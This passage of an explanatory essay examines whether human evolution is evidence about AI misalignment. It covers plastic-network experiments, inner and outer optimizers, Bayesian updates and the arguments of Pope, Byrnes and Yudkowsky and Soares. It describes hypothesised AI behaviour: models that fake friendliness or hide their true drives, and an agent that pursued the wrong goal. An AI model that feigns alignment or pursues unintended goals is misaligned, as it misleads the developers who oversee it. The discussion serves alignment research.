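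The experiments cannot show how large this effect is in people, partly because the simulated lifetimes are so short. At Pope's rate of two updates a second, a brain would make the 1,000 updates of the walking robot's lifetime in a little over eight minutes. Miconi's networks changed their weights after each of 400 trials, and a brain would make that many updates in less than three and a half minutes. A network with so little time to learn has to inherit much of its competence in some form. Two decades of experience allow far more learning, so the experiments probably understate what experience contributes to human values.

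### Whether directly trained networks are different

The fourth premise is about what the outer optimizer sets, and it is easy to confuse this with the kind of optimizer. Both evolution and gradient descent can set weights that then stay fixed, and both can set a rule that goes on changing the weights:

| Outer optimizer | Sets weights that stay fixed | Sets how weights change during a lifetime |
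|---|---|---|
| Evolution | Najarro and Risi's comparison networks | Chalmers; Najarro and Risi's plastic networks |
| Gradient descent | Wang and colleagues' gambling network | Miconi and colleagues; Shervani-Tabar and Rosenbaum |

Using gradient descent therefore does not by itself avoid the problems of two-level optimization. The line between the columns is also not sharp. In differentiable plasticity, training adjusts both the fixed and the plastic part of every connection, so gradient descent can gradually move each connection from one column toward the other.

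A defender can accept all of this and still reply that today's large AI systems mostly get their abilities from directly trained weights, whatever is possible in a small plastic network. Pope adds that anyone who wanted to repeat what happened in human evolution would have to build an inner learner whose own objective leaves out human values, give it about a billion times more optimization than the outer process, and let it run without supervision. The walking robot meets a version of the first and last conditions, since its rules contained no term for distance and ran unchecked throughout each lifetime, but it comes nowhere near the billionfold difference in optimization.

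Pope also doubts that developers would want such a disparity. MAML, which adapts a network with a few gradient steps, used 10 to 40 times more computation in its inner loop than in its outer one, and later researchers got similar results after removing nearly all of the inner loop. Mowshowitz objects that the billionfold ratio is arbitrary, because the outer process loses control of the inner one once the inner one is better at the relevant kind of optimization.

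Fixed weights do not rule out an inner learner either, as Wang and colleagues' gambling network shows. Some commentators see a closer parallel to a lifetime in language models that reason at great length before they answer, since a lot of problem solving then happens between two weight updates. Defenders of the argument reply that training can reward or penalize the steps of such reasoning, and that the model keeps its trained weights from one problem to the next, whereas evolution could not reward or penalize an animal's thoughts or carry them into the next lifetime. Both points are correct, and they weaken the parallel without removing it.

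Yudkowsky and Soares agree that evolution and gradient descent differ in how much they can specify, but they think the difference makes AI more dangerous. In early human groups, looking like a good friend was an advantage. A small genome could not hold a complete guide to faking friendship, so selection produced people who really cared about their friends, which was simpler. Gradient descent adjusts billions of numbers and can store a huge variety of conversational patterns, so the simpler solution is less necessary.

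Their argument assumes that a tight limit on inherited information pushes an optimizer toward general dispositions rather than collections of special cases. The plasticity experiments only weakly support this assumption. Merging the rules of Pedersen and Risi's robot did not clearly improve how well it coped with new bodies, and varied selection conditions seemed to matter more than a short genome. None of these robots interacted socially, so the experiments provide some evidence about generalization broadly but very little about honesty.

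*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, a reply to the book, proposes an analogy that falls between the two positions. Unlike natural selection, which has no plan, a breeder is an intelligent selector who picks the animals that show a wanted trait, much as developers reward the outputs they want. The analogy doesn't settle what the selected animals want, because a breeder too can judge only what he can observe.

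### If the argument is sound

If the argument is sound, the human case is weak evidence about AI. Pope goes further, claiming in his title that evolution provides no evidence for a sharp left turn. He also holds that the gap between human values and genetic fitness provides no evidence about AI. Mowshowitz replies that if humans consciously pursued genetic fitness and had built their civilization slowly over millions of years, everyone would have found this reassuring, so the opposite observation must be at least slightly worrying.

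The logic is right, but "slightly" can be very small. Suppose that someone puts the chance that AI systems will generally pursue the wrong goals at 30%. Suppose also that a gap between human goals and fitness was 99% likely if optimizers generally have this problem and 95% likely if they do not, because evolution's two levels would have produced a gap anyway. These numbers are invented, but they show how the two sides can both have a point:

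| Observation | Chance of wrong goals in AI afterward |
|---|---|
| Humans do not pursue fitness | 30.9% |
| Humans do pursue fitness | 7.9% |

The observed gap raises the estimate by less than one percentage point, although its absence would have lowered the estimate a great deal. Someone who accepts the four premises should make roughly this kind of update and keep any concern they had for other reasons.

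One such ground is the agent that learned to run to the right instead of pursuing the coin, even though its developers had trained its weights directly. Misleading training conditions alone can therefore create a gap between the outer objective and an agent's behavior, without the two levels Pope describes. Simplicia, a character in *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue about this dispute, replies that developers train networks for very specific tasks all the time. Direct training does often work, but the coin agent shows that it can fail.

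Byrnes accepts most of what the defenders say about genomes but is still worried. He replaces evolution with Ev, an imaginary designer who built humans 100,000 years ago and wanted them to have high genetic fitness. Ev gives them a powerful learning algorithm, adds an aversion to injury and a taste for sugar, tests the design in Africa as it was then, and leaves. When she returns in 2025, she finds ice cream, video games, birth control and drugs that suppress hunger. The drives still work as she designed them, but she would not have expected their effects in a world that humans have rebuilt.

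In this version, Ev corresponds to the programmers and human learning corresponds to AI training. The story keeps the first three premises and uses them to warn that a designer who controls only the learning algorithm and the rewards may not foresee what a capable learner will come to want. Griffioen and colleagues encountered a small case of this when their energy-based reward taught simulated agents to avoid mating, but they could change the reward. Byrnes is concerned about changes that the learners themselves cause after testing ends, when they have options that nobody had during testing.

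His comparison applies best to future systems that keep learning and inventing on their own, and less well to a system with fixed weights that developers trained on examples of the behavior they want.

Some writers deny that evolution failed at all. In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, Jacob Cannell argues that the rise of human intelligence hugely increased evolutionary success by evolution's own measure. There are about eight billion humans and only a few hundred thousand chimpanzees. But Byrnes notes that birth rates in most countries are now too low to keep their populations from shrinking. Whether the outcome is a success depends on when one measures it, and on whether one counts the humans alive or looks at how hard each of them tries to have descendants. The human case is harder for both sides to interpret than the plasticity experiments because nature has no explicit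 score that everyone can agree on, like the one written into the program in those experiments.

The learning-machinery argument supports optimism only if direct training usually produces the goals developers intend. Barnett and colleagues support this assumption with evidence from language models, which became much more controllable from GPT-1 to GPT-5 as OpenAI found and corrected problems, and which rarely behave as though they had hostile aims. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that developers trained these models to sound friendly, so friendly conversation reveals little about what drives them. The four premises do not help decide between these readings, because no genome produced the networks in dispute.
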